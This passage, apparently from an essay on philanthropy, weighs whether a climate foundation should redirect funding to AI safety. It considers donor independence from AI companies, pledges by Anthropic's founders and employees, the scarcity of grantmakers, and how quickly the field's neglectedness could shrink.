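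The reply is that a climate donor controls only her own money, and she can give it now. Anthropic's founders can still revoke their pledges, and many employees can't sell their pledged shares until spring 2027. A group that investigates AI companies also has good reason to want a funder whose wealth doesn't depend on those companies, though a climate foundation's endowment may well include shares in technology companies.

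A climate foundation could also bring grantmakers, who are scarcer than money in AI safety. They would know how to judge a policy campaign but not a proposal for interpretability research, so they would be most useful in AI governance, at least at first.

AI safety's advantage in neglectedness could also disappear before a foundation has finished moving its money. If a fifth of Ransohoff's estimated $37 billion a year went to AI safety, the field would receive $7.4 billion, more than climate foundations gave in 2024. On neglectedness alone, donors should then move money from AI safety to climate. That would be hard for a foundation that had spent three years closing its climate programme, which is a good reason for a foundation to make a one-off AI safety grant in 2026 and keep its climate staff.
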